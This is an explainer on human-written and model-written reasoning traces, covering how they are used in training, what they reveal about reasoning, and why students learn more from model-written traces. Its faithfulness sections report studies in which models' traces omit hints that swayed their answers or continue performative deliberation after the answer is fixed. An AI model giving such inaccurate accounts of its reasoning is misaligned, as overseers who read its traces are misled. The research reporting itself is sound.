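# Model-written and human-written reasoning data for training and evaluating language models

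## Kinds of reasoning data and how models are trained on them

A reasoning trace is a written sequence of steps that leads to an answer, such as a pupil's worked solution to an arithmetic problem or the steps a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude may write out before it replies. These chatbots run on language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it produces text by choosing one token after another. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of general text. They then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen material. Reasoning traces have become an important part of that material because models that write out steps before answering tend to solve more problems than models that answer at once.

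People write some reasoning traces, and language models now write millions more. Much of the disagreement about reasoning data comes from treating "human" and "synthetic" as cleanly separate categories.

### One problem in six forms

A ten-year-old could solve this problem. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives 8 pencils to her teacher and splits the rest equally among herself and three friends. How many does each person get?

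| Kind of data | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Polished human solution | 3 × 12 = 36, less 8 leaves 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7 each. |
| Think-aloud transcript | "Three twelves, thirty-six. Take off eight, twenty-eight. Three friends, so twenty-eight by three is nine and... no, that's not coming out. Oh, she gets some too. Four. Seven." |
| Human rationale | "7, because Maya is one of the people sharing." |
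| Step labels on a pupil's attempt | 3 × 12 = 36: right. 36 − 8 = 28: right. 28 ÷ 3 = 9 remainder 1: wrong. |
| Synthetic trace | "Okay, 3 boxes of 12 is 36 pencils. She gives away 8, so 28 are left. Now, is that three people or four? Wait, Maya keeps a share too, so four. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Check: 4 × 7 + 8 = 36. Good." |
| Human solution rewritten by a model | "First, we find the total: 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. After Maya gives 8 away, 28 remain. Maya and her three friends make 4 people. Therefore, each person receives 28 ÷ 4 = 7 pencils." |

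The polished solution is what a person writes once the answer is known, and it leaves out the wrong turn. The think-aloud transcript records what someone says while solving the problem, so it includes the wrong turn and the moment of noticing it. A rationale is a short explanation attached to an answer, and this one gives the key point without the arithmetic. Step labels are judgements about each step of somebody else's trace.

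Of the six, the polished solution and the transcript are clearly human, and the synthetic trace, which a language model generated from the bare problem, is clearly synthetic. Rationales and step labels are human or synthetic depending on who supplied them. Here a person did, but developers also use language models for both jobs. The rewritten solution is harder to classify. A model produced every token, so the text is synthetic, but the route to the answer came from a person, and a model that can rephrase a solution may not be able to find one. The human solver also divided by 4 without saying why, while the rewrite explains where the 4 comes from. That step could be credited to the person, who must have had it in mind, or to the model, which wrote it down. The rewrite is machine data if the question is what text a student model learned to reproduce, but mostly human if the question is who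 solved the problem.

Many reasoning datasets mix human and model writing. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, is usually treated as human data, and people did write its solutions. But Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues gave the writers sample questions from the language model GPT-3, which they could use unchanged, adapt or ignore (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Hard-coded rules and a second model then inserted calculator annotations into the finished solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes the opposite mixture. A model found the solutions, and human annotators reworded some of its traces in a more natural, conversational style. Another model then imitated the rewordings to produce more, which people checked. This process partly explains why R1's traces often use "I", whereas an earlier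 version of the model more often wrote "we" or no pronoun.

### Training on traces that someone supplies

The simplest way to use a trace is supervised fine-tuning: the developer shows the model a problem and adjusts the model until it finds the given trace, token by token, more probable. Write *x* for the problem and *y*₁, ..., *y*ₜ for the tokens of the trace and answer, with *θ* standing for the model's parameters, the many numbers that training changes. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens:

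$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the surprising tokens do most of the work. Suppose the model, having read "28 ÷", strongly expects "3". The "4" in the polished solution then makes a large contribution, and training pushes the model towards counting Maya. But "Therefore" in the rewritten solution is a token like any other, and if the model did not expect it, training pushes just as hard there. A model picks up its source's manner of writing together with its arithmetic. Nothing in the formula measures correctness either, and a trace that divided by 3 would train the model to divide by 3. (The same sum, averaged per token and taken before any training, gives a text's familiarity to the model, which matters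 for which source it learns more from.)

Developers usually leave the tokens of the question out of the sum, and they have to decide whether the answer goes before or after the trace. According to *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of training, the most common arrangement puts the trace first, so that the model can break the problem into parts before answering. Putting the answer first gives faster replies and prevents an early mistake in the trace from making the answer wrong, but the model loses the chance to break the problem down first.

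In 2021 the supplied traces came from people. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelance contractors, and later a data-labelling firm, to write GSM8K's problems and solutions, and told them to explain their work as fully as they could. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any whose answers disagreed. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a full worked solution, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.

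Writing out steps before answering helped on GSM8K but hurt on MATH. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote a solution first and 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the answer. On MATH, where the models tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of problems, training on the worked solutions improved accuracy by 10% in relative terms, but models that wrote out their own steps before answering did worse than models that answered straight away. One plausible reason is that competition problems gave these models more chances to make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of the time could not correct an error partway through a solution, so one mistake usually ruined the rest. Current reasoning models do correct themselves partway through, and the MATH result is now only of historical interest.

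Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, with the same loss, whether a person or a model wrote the trace. Developers call it distillation when a student model trains on traces generated by a stronger teacher model. In this basic form, the student learns only from the teacher's text.

### Training on a model's own attempts

Paying people to write traces is expensive, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) thought it infeasible to build such a dataset for every interesting kind of problem. Their alternative, *STaR*, needed only a handful of example rationales and a large set of questions with known answers. They showed a model ten worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and had it write a rationale and an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions. They discarded every rationale that led to a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the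 rest, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. This is self-training with a final-answer filter, which keeps any trace whose final answer matches the known one. The filter doesn't check the steps, so flawed reasoning can get through.

The loop produces no traces for problems the model never solves, so progress eventually stops. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answers to problems it had failed and prompted it to write rationales leading to them. They removed these hints before training, so the examples looked as if the model had solved the problems without help. On CommonsenseQA, their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% after sixteen rounds, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without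 rationales.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists STaR under data curated by preferences and model judges, which is odd because STaR filters with an answer key and needs no judge. Labels for kinds of synthetic data are not yet settled, so it is safer to ask how a dataset was made than to rely on its category.

The filter also connects self-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their procedure approximates following this gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters:

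$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\hat{r}_i, \hat{y}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here the model has written the rationale *r̂* and the answer *ŷ*, and 𝟙 is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rest of the formula is the log-probability from the fine-tuning loss, now computed on the model's own text and multiplied by 0 when the answer is wrong.

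Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works similarly but makes finer distinctions, and it also uses wrong attempts. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek's developers supplied questions and a way of checking answers, but no reasoning traces. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one or whose code passed tests, and a second reward covered the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an algorithm that converts each attempt's reward *r* into an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 attempts. If 4 attempts are right and 12 wrong, and all follow the format, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others,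 within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from. The developers left out mathematical proofs because the method needs answers that a program can check.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though this stage of training included no example traces that did so.

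### Why DeepSeek did not start from human demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons for skipping the usual first round of supervised fine-tuning. Human-annotated traces are hard to collect at scale and carry human cognitive biases. A model that imitates them can do no better than the examples and will not discover ways of reasoning that people would not use. According to an appendix, the responses people write for fine-tuning also often omit explicit reflection and verification.

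The last reason is the most plausible. The polished solution to the pencil problem doesn't include a check or show that someone might forget to count Maya. But this objection applies much less to think-aloud transcripts, where people doubt and correct themselves all the time, than to solutions written up afterwards.

The paper's introduction hypothesizes that demonstrations would limit the model's performance, but R1-Zero's success shows only that they were unnecessary at this stage. By the paper's own account, the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model already contained a large amount of reasoning text in mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning had plausible attempts to select from because the base model had already been trained on so many solutions.

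DeepSeek used human input again for the released model, R1. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so R1 was first trained on the reworded traces described earlier to give it a more readable style. The intermediate model from this stage scored only 59.0% on AIME, below R1-Zero's score. The paper attributes the drop to the small size of the starting set, and the solutions in that set were R1-Zero's own, so the drop is not good evidence that human style harms reasoning. Later rounds raised R1's score to 79.8%. One of them was large-scale self-training. The developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. The mathematical examples average about 6,100 tokens. One of them, a competition problem, contains the line "Wait,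 that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". The style of such a line cannot show whether it reflects any checking inside the model, which is a question of faithfulness.

### What developers use in 2026

DeepSeek almost immediately used R1's traces to train other models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that the company fine-tuned a family of smaller models on the roughly 800,000 examples, and that these did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher called R1 "quite influential". *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes distillation as the practical choice for smaller models, since capable teacher models have already produced traces in bulk and fine-tuning on them gives competitive results without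 reinforcement learning.

Published training reports from 2026 mostly combine the methods, and most of the reasoning text in them comes from models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), for example, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 1.2 million traces for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and 477,642 for a much larger one. The teacher made more attempts at the harder problems, and in some traces it improved on its own earlier solution. The smaller model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,847 programming problems, with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. On a smaller scale, *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), an entry in a question-answering competition, used a DeepSeek model to write a new trace for every item in the official dataset.

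For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this form of distillation, the student writes the text and is corrected using the teacher's token probabilities, so it does not copy finished traces.

Synthetic solutions also appear in general training mixtures. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA collection in which Qwen and DeepSeek models had written step-by-step solutions to science and mathematics questions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. This list covers training as a whole, so readers can't tell from it how much of the reasoning data people wrote.

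People still supply many of the problems, answer keys and tests that this work depends on, and they supply traces where models' traces are scarce, as in Korean. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining manually annotated material from mathematics competitions and qualification examinations with synthetic traces, some of them machine-translated from other languages. A translated trace raises the same difficulty as the rewritten pencil solution, because a model chose the Korean words but the steps may have come from a person or a model.

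## What a written trace tells us about the reasoning behind it

A written trace can be a justification, a report, or a working part of the reasoning, and knowing who wrote it does not settle which. The polished solution to the pencil problem, which starts with 3 × 12 = 36, could be a justification, which the solver wrote so that a reader could check the answer. It could be a report of the steps the solver took, in order. It could also be a working part, if the solver wrote down 36 to avoid having to remember it. One text can be all three, but each has its own standard. A justification is good if its steps are valid and a reader can follow them, even if the solver guessed the answer. A report is good if it accurately describes what the solver did. A working part can be unreadable or even false, as long as the answer depends on it.

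Human data come in all of these forms. The full explanations people wrote for GSM8K are justifications. Think-aloud transcripts are meant to be reports. When people do long multiplication on paper, the writing is part of the reasoning, because few people can hold all the intermediate products in their heads.

The text of a synthetic trace can be part of the computation that produces the answer. Once a model has written "28", every later step can use that number. But the model also does a lot of computation between tokens that doesn't appear in the text, and it can have an answer ready before it writes the first step.

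### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud put into words whatever is in short-term memory, the small store (perhaps four familiar items) that holds what they are attending to. On this account, talking may slow the work a little but should not change its course, because people say only what they were already attending to. The transcript therefore leaves out anything that never enters short-term memory.

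People can report the intermediate steps of their reasoning only if those steps pass through short-term memory. Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 from long-term memory, with no intermediate step to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 has to work out 7 × 45 = 315, carrying a 3, before reaching 765, and can report doing so. With practice, steps that a beginner attends to one by one eventually run without leaving anything in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A skilled solver's transcript therefore tends to omit the most practised steps, so a step's absence is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who called a transcript "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

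A written trace also depends on the instructions people were given. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend a warm-up such as multiplying 24 by 36 mentally while thinking aloud, which yields fragments like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty" rather than a presentable solution. People who have to explain their thinking must make it clear to a listener, and they tend to switch to orderly methods that are easier to describe. This often changes their performance, usually for the better. A dataset of explanations may therefore record better reasoning than the same people do in silence, which helps in training a model but makes the dataset less suitable for studying how people ordinarily think.

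Ericsson and Simon cite some thirty studies to support their view that thinking aloud under proper instructions leaves the sequence of thoughts unchanged. But later experimenters found that talking can interfere with recognising faces or solving insight puzzles, where the steps are hard to put into words. It is less likely to interfere with arithmetic.

### Why people get their own reasons wrong

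Nisbett and Wilson (1977) were much more pessimistic in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

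In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer a why-question by picking a plausible cause, not by looking back at the process, and that they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

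Nisbett and Wilson said they picked situations in which they expected errors, so these studies cannot show how often people are wrong in general. Ericsson and Simon also blamed the questions, because many came well after the event and people could answer them without recalling what they had been thinking. They would instead ask people during the task, or straight after it, what was in their minds. Such reports appear much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

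Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon's theory requires. But the two pairs interpret one famous experiment differently. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as a hint, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards.

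Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who recalled more than one step in the solution mentioned the hint, so the others may not have retained it. Nisbett and Wilson point to some people who had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. Forgetting does not easily explain why they named the wrong cause.

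Among reasoning data, rationales are the least reliable evidence of how someone reached an answer. A rationale such as "7, because Maya is one of the people sharing" explains the answer after the fact, and a person could write it no matter how they arrived at 7. Steps spoken during the work deserve more trust, although they may still leave out what caused a choice.

### Do transcripts add anything to behaviour?

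If transcripts were only after-the-fact stories, they should do little to help predict what the speaker does next. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. Seventy-two people reasoned aloud before each of 19 risky choices between two options. A language model then wrote small programs, each a hypothesis about how a particular person turns possible gains, losses and probabilities into a choice. It worked from either the person's choices alone or the choices and the transcript. Each program's score depended on how well it fitted ten choices left out of the model's prompt, with a penalty for complexity.

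The transcripts led to a better-scoring program for 59.7% of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). For 69.4%, the best program belonged to a different family from the best one based on choices alone. Many of the programs based on choices alone calculated a value for each of the two options and compared those values directly. With transcripts, 57% of these were replaced by programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

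The better fit is good evidence that speech carries information about a person's decisions that a short list of choices does not. The change of family is weaker evidence, because many programs can fit the same few choices, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often two separate searches on the same choices end in different families.

### Testing a model's trace

Researchers can change one sentence in a model's reasoning and rerun it, which they can't do with a person's thought. This lets them test experimentally for faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer.

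One test is to cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Write *x* for the question, *z* for the full trace, *z*ₙ for its first part and *y* for the answer the model eventually gave. The comparison is between two probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x, z_n) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

One way to test whether a model uses its written trace is to cut the trace short and compare the probability the model gives its final answer with the probability it gives after the full trace. If the two are about equal, the rest of the trace made no difference to the answer. If the probability is much lower with the shortened trace, the model needed what came after the cut. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) applies this test at ten points in each trace. For nearly all the models, the probability of the final answer rose as the model got more of the trace, so these models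 were using the trace.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every sentence, using three open-weight models and four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. They kept only traces that had clearly helped, and dropped any question that the model got right without one. The model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition-style mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The answer hardly changed after the jump, though the rest of the trace often contained hedging and rechecking. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in a Gemma model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. This is compatible with the steadier rise in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, which is an average over many questions, because sudden jumps at different points average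 out to a gradual rise.

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems by shifting some of the numbers by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the part up to the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. At 50% corruption, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The answer depends more on the early part, but the sentence at the jump may state the answer itself, so some of the damage may come from overwriting the answer rather than from breaking the reasoning.

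Other researchers look inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer partway through a trace. They compared it with the answers the model gave when made to stop reasoning early, and with the predictions of a second language model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of mostly factual knowledge, DeepSeek-R1's answer was usually detectable in its activations long before the second model could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved together as the trace went on. The rates at which the probe and the second model improved differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

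One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned one option a probability of more than 90% from the start, yet the trace included a stated need to "recall" the term and three passes through all four options.

Even so, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as common per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout (0.020) as in the other traces (0.045). A "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the answer was unsettled at some point in the trace, but Boppana and colleagues could not reliably tie individual second thoughts to shifts inside the model.

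*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar internal signal on nine models and seven benchmarks. The signal and the text matched on whether the model had reached its answer in only 61.9% of steps. Replacing the text of steps where the signal had stopped moving changed accuracy by just −0.002. But the signal shows only when the model reached its answer, so a trace that lags behind it might still correctly describe how the model got there.

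Another test is to plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions this known influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint towards a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 runs with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. According to a model judge, the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Traces acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when the model was told that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when the answer supposedly came from a stolen key.

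The exact rates deserve little weight. When hints cited a Stanford professor's opinion, Young's model judge classified 53.9% of cases as acknowledging the hint, while Young's other classifier, which began with keyword matching, put the figure at 97.3%. Young's overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints.

A rougher keyword count shows a much larger gap between the trace and the reply that follows it. About 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. The reply is meant for the user, so it unsurprisingly looks more like a justification than a report of the reasoning.

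Training can make traces more likely to omit what influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. The model increasingly followed even the wrong hints, but its traces seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made the traces mention hints substantially more often. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened the causal chain from problem to reasoning to answer. Worked examples in the prompt strengthened it, but using a larger model alone did not.

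### A right answer that the trace did not produce

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives a simple way to find suspicious traces. The experimenter finds a question the model gets wrong, adds a hint such as "I think the answer is 7, but I'm not sure", and keeps the new trace if the answer is now right and the trace never mentions the hint.

Here is how that might go with the pencil problem. The runs are invented, and the last two go beyond the recipe.

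| Run | Hint | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Divides 28 by three friends | 9, with 1 left over |
| 2 | "7" | "28 pencils remain. Maya and her friends make four people. 28 ÷ 4 = 7." | 7 |
| 3 | "7" | Experimenter removes the whole trace | 7 |
| 4 | "7" | Experimenter changes "four people" to "five people" and "28 ÷ 4 = 7" to "28 ÷ 5" | 7 |

The trace in run 2 is correct and easy to read. Runs 1 and 2 show that the hint changed the answer, but they do not show that the trace had no effect on it. The hint might have led the model to look for a fourth person, in which case the division would have helped produce the answer. Runs 3 and 4 are evidence against this, because the model gives 7 with no trace and still gives 7 when the trace points to a different answer. The model is like a pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out a neat solution. A filter that checks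 only the final answer would keep the run 2 trace, and so would a careful reader who checked every step.

Developers sometimes deliberately create traces that don't report how a model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, gave their model answers and had it write rationales to justify them. Training on data that included these rationales still worked, so a trace can be useful for training without being a true report.

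### What people can follow and what models learn from

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether traces must also make sense to people in order to be useful for training. They used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about which events happened at the same time, each with a passage containing the relevant facts. They took 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing, and prepared four kinds of trace:

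- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces, in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's traces
- short, correct traces from a program that extracted the relevant facts from the passage

Two Llama models and two Qwen models were fine-tuned on each kind. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces ranked at the bottom with deliberately incorrect traces, below the summaries and explanations.

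Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples and rated them. These are some of the scores:

| Trace | Could follow each step (higher is better) | Consistent with the facts (higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) | Frustration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
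| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's correct traces | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The differences between R1's traces and the program's were statistically significant on every measure. People clearly preferred the traces that helped the models least, and they struggled with the ones that usually helped most.

This does not mean that confusing text is good for models, because the four kinds of trace also differ in length, author and style. R1's traces may teach models more just because they contain more of the working. No person wrote any of the traces, so the study cannot rank human solutions. It also uses "faithfulness" in a different sense. Readers judged whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the facts in the passage, which assesses how well it justifies the answer. They could not tell from five examples whether a trace had produced its answer.

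### How human and synthetic traces fail

Neither human transcripts nor model-written traces give direct access to reasoning. Human transcripts usually leave out too much, because people don't voice practised steps or sudden recognitions and, when asked why, fill the gaps with plausible reasons. Model-written traces more often include too much. A model can keep writing out deliberation after it has settled on an answer, and this padding makes it easy to overlook an influence that was left out of the trace. How far to trust a trace also depends on the task, since a person's is least complete on familiar problems and a model's seems to be least informative on easy ones.

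The remedies also differ. With people, researchers can do most before or during the task, by asking them to report their thoughts as they work instead of giving reasons. A finished human solution is very hard to test afterwards if there is no record of how its author came to write it. Anyone who can run the model that wrote a synthetic trace can still cut or alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Someone who has only the text, as is common with published datasets, cannot run this test.

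## Which source models learn more from, and why

In most direct comparisons, a student model learns more from another model's traces than from human traces for the same problems. This is true even when all the human traces are correct, and sometimes even when all the other model's traces end in a wrong answer. The leading explanation is that the other model's traces are more familiar to the student, meaning that the student assigns them a higher probability before training on them. Familiarity explains a good part of the results, but a text can be familiar and still teach the student nothing, so a trace's content matters too.

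### Measuring familiarity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. For a problem *x* and a trace with tokens *y*₁, ..., *y*ₜ, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the fine-tuning loss averaged over the tokens. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means it predicted every token with certainty.

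Here are two ways to write the last step of the pencil problem, with invented probabilities.

| Version | Tokens and the probability the student gives each | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Terse human solution | 28 (0.5), ÷ (0.8), 4 (0.1), = (0.9), 7 (0.9), each (0.05) | 2.9 |
| Model's version | Maya (0.3), and (0.9), three (0.6), friends (0.9), make (0.4), 4 (0.9), people (0.8), 28 (0.6), ÷ (0.9), 4 (0.95), = (0.95), 7 (0.95) | 1.4 |

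The log probabilities of the six tokens in the human version sum to −6.43, an average of −1.07 per token, so the perplexity is exp(1.07), or 2.9. For the twelve tokens in the model's version, the sum is −3.94 and the average is −0.33, so the perplexity is 1.4.

Two tokens contribute most of the human version's perplexity. "Each" is surprising only because of the phrasing, while "4" is surprising because the writer skipped a step. In the model's version, the same "4" comes after the people have been counted and is almost certain. Perplexity does not distinguish an unusual word from a missing step, which makes many of the experiments below hard to interpret. It is also an average, so a long trace full of predictable words has low perplexity whether or not it contains anything useful.

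### Where the explanation comes from

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained two students, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on up to 1,000 problems from each of five datasets: GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, the commonsense question set ECQA, and two small programming sets. The students trained on either the human solutions or solutions that GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 had written for the same problems. Training on GPT-4's solutions instead of human ones raised Mistral's accuracy from 43.4% to 59.7% on GSM8K and from 20.6% to 30.2% on algebra. Some gains were tiny, such as Llama's rise from 20.0% to 20.2% on one of the programming sets. Before training, the model-written solutions had lower perplexity than the human ones under both students.

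Training on human-written data also did more damage to other skills. Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before this training, 25.8% after training on ECQA's human rationales, and 46.2% when trained instead on GPT-4's answers to the same questions. One plausible reason is that fitting unfamiliar text requires larger changes to the model, which disrupt its existing skills.

GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, but the added detail probably doesn't explain their advantage. Ren and colleagues found that extra detail helped little and sometimes hurt. When they had GPT-4 write even more detailed solutions, raising the average length from 329 to 452 tokens, Mistral's accuracy on algebra fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. When GPT-4 instead expanded the human solutions step by step, to 484 tokens, accuracy was 22.3%.

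Another experiment compared differently worded versions of the same answers. On algebra, Mistral reached 30.3% with low-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers and 23.1% with high-perplexity ones. This probably isn't a clean test of familiarity. In the parallel experiment with Claude, all six scores for the low-perplexity sets are identical to the scores for Claude's original answers, so the comparison was apparently between original answers and rewordings of them. Rewording can make an answer worse as well as less familiar.

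A better test had the student write a solution and GPT-4 correct it with as few changes as possible. For Mistral, the corrected solutions had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for GPT-4's own, and they were shorter. Mistral learned about equally well from both. It scored 31.4% on algebra with the corrected solutions and 30.2% with GPT-4's, and 56.2% and 59.7% on GSM8K. So a trace can be useful without a stronger model's style or length. But familiarity can't be all that matters, because the corrected solutions would then have led to clearly higher scores.

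### Traces with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, asked whether a trace's correctness matters more than its closeness to what the student would write. They compared human traces, synthetic traces with right answers and synthetic traces with wrong answers. For the synthetic traces, they had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each training problem 64 times, then picked one right and one wrong attempt at random.

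Their main students were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the last part of each name gives the size in billions of parameters. The tasks were MATH, GSM8K, a set of short Python exercises called MBPP, and Countdown, in which the solver must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Countdown comes without human solutions. These are the highest accuracies that the students reached:

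| Task | Student | Human traces | Synthetic, wrong answers | Synthetic, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
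| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 21% | 38% |

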